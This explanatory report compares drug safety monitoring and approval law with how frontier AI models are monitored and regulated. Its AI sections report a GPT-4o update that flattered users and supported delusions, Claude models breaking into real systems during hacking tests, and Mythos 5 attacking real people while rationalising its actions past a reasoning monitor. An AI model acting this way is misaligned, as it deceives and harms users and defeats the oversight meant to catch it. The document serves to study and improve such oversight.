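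### From a report to a signal

A useful report gives the drug, dose, batch and treatment dates, describes what happened, and lists the patient's other medicines and illnesses. A coder translates the reporter's words into standard terms from MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical events, so that "threw up" and "vomiting" are counted together. If some cases of liver damage are coded as "jaundice" and others as "hepatitis", each count may be too small to attract attention, so analysts also search groups of related terms. They remove duplicates too, because a patient and a doctor may report the same case.

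Analysts then look for events that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug with the event, b is the number that link it with any other event, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose a database has 200 reports about a drug, of which 20 concern liver injury, so a is 20 and b is 180. For all other drugs, 100 reports concern liver injury and 9,700 concern something else. Liver injury makes up 10 per cent of the drug's reports and 1.02 per cent of the others, which gives a PRR of about 9.8. If liver injury had made up the same share of the drug's reports as it did of the others, there would have been about two such reports instead of 20.

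In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues in Britain proposed looking more closely at any pair with at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a statistical test suggesting that chance was an unlikely explanation. They tried this on 15 new drugs and found 481 such pairs. About 70 per cent were known side effects, 13 per cent were probably due to the disease under treatment, and the remaining 17 per cent needed investigation. A high PRR is therefore a reason to read the reports but does not prove that the drug did harm.

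### Why the ratio does not measure risk

The PRR formula leaves out how many people took the drug, so the 200 reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. A PRR of 9.8 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver injury 9.8 times as likely.

The ratio also depends on how often people report other reactions. Suppose a news story about headaches prompts another 1,800 headache reports from people on the same drug. Then b rises from 180 to 1,980, liver injury falls to 1 per cent of the drug's reports, and the PRR drops to 0.98. The signal disappears even though the drug injures as many livers as before. *Drug-induced adverse events in modern pharmacotherapy* warns that publicity and duplicate reports can also inflate a signal.

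Most side effects never reach a database. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was 85 per cent. Twenty reports would therefore represent about 133 cases at the lower rate of under-reporting and about 333 at the higher one, and nobody knows which rate applies to a given drug in a given year. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), an account by FDA staff and academic researchers, says the agency cannot calculate true rates from these reports because of under-reporting and the lack of accurate data on drug use.

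Reports are more informative when the number of doses is known. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US database of vaccine reports helped to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosing for boys aged 12 to 17. Health authorities knew how many doses people had received, so Matthew Oster and colleagues could calculate a rate of about 106 reports per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17. Some cases may have gone unreported, but this rate, unlike a PRR, can be compared with the normal rate of the illness.

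### Deciding whether the drug was the cause

Reviewers first check the timing. The drug cannot have caused an injury that began before the first dose, and most drug injuries begin within a typical period after treatment starts. Reviewers then ask whether the patient got better after stopping the drug, which pharmacologists call dechallenge. Recovery is only moderate evidence that the drug caused the injury, because many illnesses go away on their own.

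If the same injury returns when a patient takes the drug again, which is called rechallenge, the evidence is much stronger. Doctors rarely do this on purpose after a serious reaction, because the second one may be worse. Most rechallenges happen by accident, when a patient goes back to a product without realising that it caused the illness.

Reviewers also have to rule out other explanations, which can be difficult even for specialists. The US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, a group of hospitals, has studied patients with suspected drug injuries since 2004. When Timothy Davern and colleagues tested stored blood from 318 of its patients, they found signs of recent hepatitis E infection in nine. The virus, rather than a drug, had probably caused most of those nine injuries.

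Finally, reviewers put the case into a category. One widely used scale runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with two further categories for reports that lack enough information. Choosing a category relies heavily on judgement. Ball and colleagues describe an FDA study in which three experts rated the same reports. The researchers then reduced the ratings to two groups, separating reports in which the drug was at least a possible cause from the rest. All three experts agreed on 61 per cent of reports, which is better than the 25 per cent expected from tossing coins, but they still disagreed on more than a third.

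### Liver injury from green tea extract and turmeric

Supplements are hard for this system to monitor because a product may contain ingredients not listed on its label. In 2014 Victor Navarro and colleagues reported that herbal and dietary supplements had caused 130 of the liver network's 839 cases, and that the supplements' share had risen from 7 to 20 per cent in about a decade. The cases came from a few specialist hospitals, so these figures do not show how often supplements injure people nationally.

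The green tea extract in a slimming pill can supply a much larger dose of the tea's compounds at once than the drink does. In 2021 Jay Hoofnagle and colleagues attributed 40 of the network's 1,414 cases of liver injury to green tea. Symptoms began after a median of 72 days. Three of the patients needed a liver transplant and one died. In three cases the injury came back faster when the patient took green tea again.

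A randomised trial by Zheng Yu and colleagues (2017) supports the same conclusion. About 1,000 women took either green tea extract or a placebo for a year. The extract supplied 843 milligrams a day of the green tea compound epigallocatechin gallate. Twenty-six women on the extract developed at least moderately abnormal liver tests, compared with four on placebo. When affected women stopped taking the extract, their liver enzymes fell, and when they resumed, the enzymes rose again. The comparison group makes this better evidence than case reports, although the trial measured early signs of damage rather than liver failure.

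Chemical analysis showed that patients' own accounts can mislead because product labels are often inaccurate. Navarro's team tested 73 products that the network's patients had taken and whose labels did not mention green tea or its main compounds, the catechins. They found catechins in 29. In a later study, only 90 of 203 products had accurate labels. A doctor who relied on the label would have blamed the wrong ingredient in some of these cases, and a database built from such reports would contain the same mistakes.

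Hoofnagle and colleagues also found a gene variant called HLA-B\*35:01 in 72 per cent of the green tea patients, compared with 12 per cent of patients injured by prescription drugs and 11 per cent of the general population. HLA genes code for proteins that display fragments of other molecules to the immune system, so the finding suggests that an immune reaction is involved. The variant can also help a doctor judge a single case. If green tea and a prescription drug seem equally likely to have caused an injury, finding the variant raises the odds to about 6 to 1 in favour of green tea. The variant would be much less useful as a screening test, because about one person in nine carries it and very few carriers will ever have this injury.

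Dina Halegoua-DeMarzio and colleagues (2023) described ten patients from the network who were injured by turmeric, all since 2011 and six since 2017. Seven carried the same variant, HLA-B\*35:01. Five of the ten went to hospital and one died of liver failure. All seven products the team analysed contained turmeric, and three also contained piperine, a black pepper compound that makers add to increase absorption. Turmeric has long been a common spice, but people who cook with it do not usually take concentrated extracts with an absorption booster.

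A 2024 survey analysis by Alisa Likhitsup and colleagues found that about 3.5 per cent of US adults had taken a turmeric supplement in the previous month. Ten cases are few among so many users, so the risk to any one of them is probably small. But dividing the ten cases by the number of users would badly understate that risk, because the network counts only patients whose doctors suspect a supplement and refer them.

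Regulators can act before they know the exact rate. In 2022 the European Union limited the daily dose of epigallocatechin gallate in food supplements to less than 800 milligrams and required warnings on the label. The limit keeps green tea available while ruling out the dose women took in the trial.

### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for similar monitoring of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, developed the idea into five practices:

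| Practice | With medicines | Proposed for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Longer studies in more varied patients, and periodic safety reports | Tests on data from other hospitals and later dates, and studies of how staff use the system |
| Case reports | Patients, doctors and companies report suspected harm | Anyone in contact with the system reports the error, the software version and the circumstances |
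| Standard data | MedDRA and common report formats | Shared terms for data, equipment and models |
| Judging cause | Stopping the drug or giving it again | Reproducing the error, then removing parts of the system one at a time |
| Sharing findings | Labels that list side effects by frequency and seriousness | Similar documents for staff and patients, and a public database |

The proposal covers the people around the system as well as the software. An AI tool that reads scans can fail because a hospital bought a new scanner or because nurses misread the tool's output, and an automatic log of the software's steps might not record either problem. Balendran and colleagues also warn against switching off a faulty system without finding out what went wrong, since a hospital may have come to depend on it.

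Hospitals have put some of this into practice. *State of the AI* describes a radiology programme that began developing its own algorithms in 2019 and started monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024, with a separate plan for each. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 published frameworks emphasised monitoring and maintenance, but these are only recommendations, and the count does not show how many hospitals follow them. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* gives a sensible minimum for a monitoring plan. Staff should write the plan before they start using the system, and it should name the person responsible, the results that trigger an alert and the conditions for going back to an earlier version.

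Case reporting has made less progress. Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards across all industries since 2014. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on news stories, so they probably over-represent dramatic failures and miss routine ones. They also lack the clinical detail a reviewer would need to judge what caused an incident.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

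General-purpose chatbots do not go through medical monitoring, but OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o followed much the same steps. The update had passed most of the company's checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

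Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. The company trusted the good test results over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

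The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well in a test that measures approval, even if it wins that approval by flattering users. Drug companies would have a similar problem if they judged a sedative only by asking patients whether they enjoyed it.

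OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday the company could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people were exposed in those few days.

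OpenAI's return to the old version was in effect a dechallenge, and the excessive flattery subsided. This is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it does not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company could have tested this by retraining the model without each change in turn, but it reported no such experiment.

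OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said that behavioural problems such as deception could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates together with their known limitations. That August, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5 that sycophancy in real use was 69 per cent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show that it had started to measure sycophancy in real use, which it had previously left to testers' intuition.

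### Complete logs and exact replays

Drug reviewers can't re-examine every dose people have taken, so they have to work from patients' memories and doctors' notes. An AI developer, however, may have a record of every word its model read and wrote. Anthropic searched such records for cases like the break-ins during its hacking tests. A first scan of 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

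Complete logs help only if the search covers them. Anthropic's first scan missed a break-in from January, and the company came across it only in August, while collecting material for METR.

A developer or evaluator can also rerun an incident under changed conditions, which resembles drug rechallenge but puts no patient at risk. UK AISI did this after its July 2026 hacking test, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that its security team noticed the problem after detecting unusual data transfers leaving its systems. The model had described its targets as simulated during the test, so an obvious hypothesis was that this mistaken belief had caused its behaviour.

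*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping the recorded run just before a harmful step. The researchers edited the summary that the model used as its memory of earlier work, adding evidence that the people were real, and let it continue. A simulator with no internet access responded to its actions. If the mistaken belief had been the main cause, this evidence should have stopped the model. But with 16 such edits it still went ahead in every sample, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that doing so would harm real people. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 samples.

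The mistaken belief therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model finds excuses for an approach that would complete its task. The problem is not specific to Mythos 5, since most of the other models tested also went ahead in situations that those same models described as harmful when asked. One weakness of the method is that a model may recognise the replay as a simulation, which is why the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons.

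Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Developers who monitor a model's reasoning therefore also need evidence that does not depend on that reasoning. Network traffic provided such evidence at AISI, much as a blood test can reveal liver damage in a patient who feels well.

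### Where AI monitoring is weaker

Developers cannot always keep or read logs of conversations. The conversations may contain private medical or legal information, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no records. Automated tools that report only totals can reduce the intrusion, but a reviewer usually has to read the conversation to judge what caused harm in a particular case. Even then, the log may show that a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine, but not whether the person later did so or became ill.

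AI also has no equivalent of MedDRA. If a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion, one company might record it as sycophancy, another as a mental health risk and a third as misinformation. A PRR calculated from their reports would reflect differences in how the companies classify incidents. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development proposed a common reporting framework with 29 items, which is a start but falls short of a detailed dictionary with trained coders.

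Outsiders do not know how much people use each model, either. A developer can count sessions on its own computers, which in principle gives it a better denominator for incident rates than drug regulators have, but it rarely publishes the count by version and type of use. For models with downloadable weights, even the developer lacks the logs and the count. It can warn users about a fault and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

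### Reporting duties and deadlines

Three sets of rules now require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents:

| Rules | In force from | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition |
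| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; up to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death |

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The EU's AI Act also sets reporting deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028. Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests that for medical AI, this monitoring should cover how often doctors overrule the system and whether they use it for purposes its maker did not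 intend.

The two American laws define a reportable incident almost identically. The text of the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident
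- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which describes the act's 72-hour deadline as markedly different from California's.

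These thresholds are far higher than those for medicines. An American drug company has 15 days to report any serious reaction not already on the label, whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. The GPT-4o update would not have qualified under either state's law. Anthropic's break-ins and the AISI incident probably would not have either, since nobody reported injuries or damage on that scale, but Anthropic and AISI disclosed them anyway. The EU rules cover more incidents, because serious harm to one person's health can be enough if the model led to it.

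### What a regulator could learn from the reports

A regulator would learn quickly of a very serious event if the developer noticed it and judged that it met the definition. The regulator could then ask questions, alert other agencies and recognise when two companies had the same kind of failure. The public can also send reports to both state offices, which might bring in cases that a developer missed or preferred not to count. However, the offices are required to review only the developers' reports.

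The regulator could not work out how common a failure is. The state forms must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model, so they can omit the exact version and the number of sessions. With few reports and no standard harm codes, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would be meaningless. A company might file more reports because its models are more dangerous or because it looks harder for problems, and a regulator that punished high counts would discourage companies from looking.

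Independent researchers would learn even less. Anyone can search the FDA's database of drug reports, but California and New York exempt AI incident reports from public records requests. California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from January 2027, and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires the same from January 2028. Secrecy is reasonable while attackers could still use a security flaw, but less so once the developer has fixed it.

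A longer form would solve part of the problem with little extra work for developers. It could include fields for the model snapshot, the system prompt and tools, the number of comparable sessions, how the developer found the incident, and whether it happened again on replay. Regulators could also collect reports of less serious events in a separate, confidential, penalty-free system, as aviation authorities have long done with near misses. OpenAI's testers could have used such a system to report that a model felt slightly off.

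## Who must prove safety, and when

Monitoring protects people only if someone can act on the findings, and the law sets how much evidence they need to do so. An American drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. A supplement company can usually sell its product without approval, and the government must show that the product is dangerous. Partly for this reason, the stimulant herb ephedra stayed on sale for almost seven years after the FDA first proposed to restrict it. Current AI law is closer to the supplement rules, but some bills before the US Congress would move it closer to the drug rules.

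### Three legal routes for green tea

In the United States, a plant product's legal category depends mainly on what the seller claims it does. Epigallocatechin gallate from green tea would be a drug if a company wanted to sell it as a treatment for a disease. The company would have to send the FDA its plans and early safety data at least 30 days before testing the compound in people, then complete the usual trials and wait for approval.

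A company that makes the same claim for a whole extract is selling a botanical drug, which also needs approval. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, if people already take the extract without known problems, that experience can replace some of the animal studies normally required before early trials. But for large trials and approval, the company generally needs the same toxicity studies as for any other drug. This is sensible because traditional use is weak evidence about harms that develop slowly.

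The guidance also lets a company make up for incomplete chemical knowledge with other evidence, an approach the FDA calls the "totality of the evidence". The company can control where and how the plants grow, run chemical tests on each batch, measure the extract's biological activity, and show that several batches worked in trials.

The FDA developed this approach partly through two earlier approvals. Veregen, approved in 2006, is a green tea ointment for genital warts. Catechins make up 85 to 95 per cent of the extract, but according to the label, some of the rest is undefined and nobody knows how the ointment works. In two trials, warts cleared completely in 53.6 per cent of the 397 people who used it, compared with 35.3 per cent of the 207 who used the same ointment without the extract. Crofelemer, approved in 2012, comes from the red sap of a South American tree and treats diarrhoea in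 people taking HIV drugs. It is a mixture of molecular chains of many lengths, which chemists cannot fully separate, so the maker restricts where it collects the sap and relies partly on a test of biological activity. In the main trial, 17.6 per cent of patients responded, compared with 8 per cent on placebo.

The third route is to put the extract in a capsule and sell it as a supplement, without claiming that it treats a disease. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can do this without FDA approval. If the ingredient was already on the market when the law took effect, the company does not have to notify the FDA either. For a newer ingredient, it must usually send the agency its evidence of safety 75 days before selling the product. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the government generally has to prove that the supplement presents "a significant or unreasonable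 risk" when people use it as the label recommends.

The odd result is that the green tea ointment had to go through controlled trials, but high-dose green tea capsules, which have caused liver failure, did not.

### Ephedra

Chinese doctors have used ephedra, or ma huang, for about 2,000 years, mainly for asthma and colds. In the 1990s American companies sold it for weight loss and energy, often mixed with caffeine. Its active compounds, the ephedrine alkaloids, raise blood pressure and make the heart beat faster.

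By June 1997 the FDA had received more than 800 reports of harm from ephedra supplements. It proposed limiting them to 24 milligrams of ephedrine alkaloids a day, for no more than a week. Congress's audit office replied in 1999 that case reports could not justify those particular limits, and the FDA withdrew them the next year. The criticism was fair, because such reports rarely show which dose is safe. But the companies selling ephedra had little reason to pay for trials to find a safe dose, since they could sell it without them.

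In 2000 Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz published a review of 140 of the reports. They judged that ephedra had definitely or probably caused 31 per cent of the events and possibly caused another 31 per cent. These cases included ten deaths and 13 permanent disabilities.

The FDA did not have all the reports, because supplement companies did not have to pass on complaints. Metabolife, a leading seller, had told the agency that no customer had ever reported a serious health problem. In 2002 the company handed over records of more than 14,000 complaints. Congress's auditors found 92 serious events among them, including heart attacks, strokes and five deaths. Congress did not require companies to report serious events until 2006.

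Paul Shekelle and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed the trial evidence in 2003. People taking ephedra lost about 0.9 kilograms a month more than people on placebo, but no trial had lasted longer than six months. Ephedra and ephedrine multiplied the odds of palpitations, psychiatric symptoms and stomach trouble by 2.2 to 3.6. Nobody in the trials died or had a heart attack, but all the trials together had only enough participants to detect serious harms that affected at least 1 in 1,000 people.

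In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke during training, and the medical examiner said that ephedra had contributed. The FDA issued its ban in February 2004, effective that April. By then the agency had received reports of about 155 deaths. It could not say how many ephedra had caused, so it based its case on the herb's known effects on the heart and blood vessels and how little it benefited people.

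A supplement maker, Nutraceutical, challenged the ban in court. In 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the FDA should not have weighed the risks of a supplement against its benefits and had not proved that doses of 10 milligrams a day or less were dangerous. An appeals court reversed both rulings in 2006, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

Approval would not have guaranteed safety, since pergolide and cerivastatin were both approved drugs. But drug law would have required the companies to fill the gap in evidence about low doses by running trials before they had millions of customers. Ephedrine itself remained on sale as a non-prescription asthma drug, with set doses and warnings.

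### The case for approving AI models before release

Several people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have proposed licensing the most capable AI models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's system "approval regulation" and define it by two features. The regulator makes a company run tests, and it uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many laws have only one of these features. A government can require tests without being able to block a release, or require a licence without basing it on tests.

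*Certified Safe* (2024) makes a detailed case for this kind of regulation, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. Its application would cover the training schedule, the model's expected abilities, and the developer's security measures. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it, and could order a recall later.

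One argument for this system is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and a company that needs approval has a reason to share what it knows. Another is that few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few to examine. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies test more when a regulator sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves.

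Drug law also shows what can happen without such a check. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American company tested a liquid antibiotic in 1937 for its flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She kept finding the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until reports from Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required proof of effectiveness as well and ended approval by default.

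Aviation also has a good safety record, though not as good as *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, which leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modified version of an older design and left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. New AI models are also often modified versions of old ones, and their developers do most of the testing.

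### What would count as passing

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. One main reason is that catastrophic risk has no established indicators. Drug reviewers know many of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can count cases in a trial, whereas an AI regulator might have to judge the chance of something that has never happened. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

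In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay marked as preliminary, Carpenter (2024) suggests that regulators describe possible disasters in detail, as military planners do in war games, before trying to estimate probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell also note that drug regulators lacked good measures at first and developed them over decades, alongside pharmacology and statistics. The FDA now approves many drugs on early markers such as tumour growth, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could use a model's measured ability to help a novice make a weapon as a similar marker. Such markers can mislead, as doctors learned from heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

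Botanical drugs are only half an answer to this objection. The FDA approved Veregen without knowing everything in it or how it worked, but anyone could see whether a patient's warts had gone. The botanical rules let a company know less about its product, but it must still provide the same evidence about the outcome. With a general-purpose AI model, both the product and the outcome are uncertain.

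A regulator could still base approval on narrower questions, such as whether the safeguards on a public model stop skilled testers from getting help with a known weapon. That would not establish that the model was safe in general, but drug approval is also limited to particular uses and doses.

### Products that change

A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, but what an AI regulator would approve is less clear. Customers can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and either could change the risk. Carpenter points out that if every adaptation counted as a new product, inspectors would have too many to examine properly, while a narrow definition would let dangerous ones avoid review. *Certified Safe* proposes covering only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It acknowledges that computing power may be a poor way to tell dangerous models from safe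 ones, and that cheaper training could bring in more applications than a regulator could handle.

The product can also change after approval. Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, report on a workshop at which 29 researchers often compared medical AI to drugs. They consider the comparison useful but warn that updates, retraining and changes in how a clinic works can alter an AI system, so the treatment under study may change. Trial results may therefore not apply to later versions.

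The FDA already has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A company can include in its application a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works well for predictable updates, such as retraining a scan reader on images from more hospitals. It would work less well for unexpected effects, such as GPT-4o's flattery, so a regulator would still need monitoring and the power to recall a model.

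### Danger before approval, and delay

Approval before sale may come too late if a model can do harm during development. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, whereas thieves could copy a trained model and use it. They are concerned with development in general, not safety tests, but the incidents of 2026 showed that tests can be dangerous too. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and early versions of Mythos Preview behaved recklessly when Anthropic's staff used them.

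This is a good argument for starting the checks earlier, as *Certified Safe* proposes by requiring permission to train. Drug law similarly requires a company to submit its plans before the first human trial. But a regulator deciding whether to allow training would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, and Mythos Preview's hacking skill exceeded what its developer had aimed for.

Approval also takes time. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA has 6 to 10 months to review a new drug. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Mythos in about seven months, so a model could have been obsolete before a review of that length finished. To save time, *Certified Safe* proposes having the regulator agree on the tests during training. It still lists the burden on developers as a major challenge, along with the risk that they would secretly use unapproved models internally.

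A regulator also loses some of its leverage after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Carpenter's earlier essay cites a newer study in which more than seven in ten such commitments were late. A regulator could set an expiry date on each approval, so that developers who did not finish their studies would have to stop offering the model. AI developers also release models often, so they would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with a regulator whose approval they would need again.

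Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for requiring approval of AI may not exist yet, but that governments can create some of them by starting with lighter rules and learning from the results. They acknowledge that the weakness of this approach is that a severe enough disaster could be hard to recover from. It therefore makes sense to give a regulator emergency power now to stop a release, even if nobody can yet write a complete list of approval requirements.

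### The law in December 2026

No US statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, and neither do the EU's rules. The table orders the main rules and proposals from notification to approval:

| Rule or proposal | Status | Check on developers | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force since January 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Notification for a new supplement ingredient, without the 75-day wait |
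| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | An industry code of conduct |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors examine large developers every year | Regular factory inspections |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | Developers notify the European Commission, test their models and reduce the risks | Required tests without approval |
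| Revised FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent organisations evaluate models, and the government can block dangerous ones | The 1938 drug law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test models against government standards, and the government can block a release | The 1938 drug law, with government testing |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | The developer needs approval before release | The 1962 drug law |

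California and New York largely let developers decide how to manage the risks, and require them to publish their approach. This helps outsiders notice when a company breaks its own rules, but it doesn't stop the company from setting weak ones. The Illinois audits add an outside check, but because they are annual, a developer could release several models between audits.

The White House accord also involves auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies agreed to it in late September. The companies promised to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Open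 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The EU rules are stricter because testing is a legal duty. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers, demand information, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn. But it has to find a problem first, so these powers are closer to recall than to approval. The EU's separate rules for "high-risk" systems require a check against set standards before sale, which in many cases the company does itself.

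The three proposals in Congress go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest overall. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which addresses the danger before release, and it could limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the power to order emergency halts would apply almost immediately.

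The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator could block a model without first telling developers what counts as safe. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), calls for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which aimed to replace state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, so none of them is sure to pass.

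### Who runs the tests

Drug companies run their own trials too, or pay contractors to run them. The FDA rarely runs one. Company-run trials are reasonably trustworthy because others can see so much of them. The company must submit its plan before a trial starts, an ethics committee must approve the plan, and most trials after phase 1 must appear in a public register. The FDA can then reanalyse individual patients' data, and its inspectors visit hospitals to compare those data with the original records.

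An AI developer usually decides which tests to run, what result is good enough, and how much to publish. Carpenter and Ezell note that developers document inconsistently and may never write up some relevant tests. An outsider who reads a good result often cannot tell whether the developer ran other tests that went badly.

Two companies became somewhat more open to outside evaluation in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but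 OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

This is an improvement on evaluators who can only send prompts to a finished model. Bank examiners, however, have legal powers, and US government agencies employed more than 60,000 of them in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The AI evaluators are few and work under voluntary agreements with the companies they examine.

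The limits on publication have already affected one report. METR wrote in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

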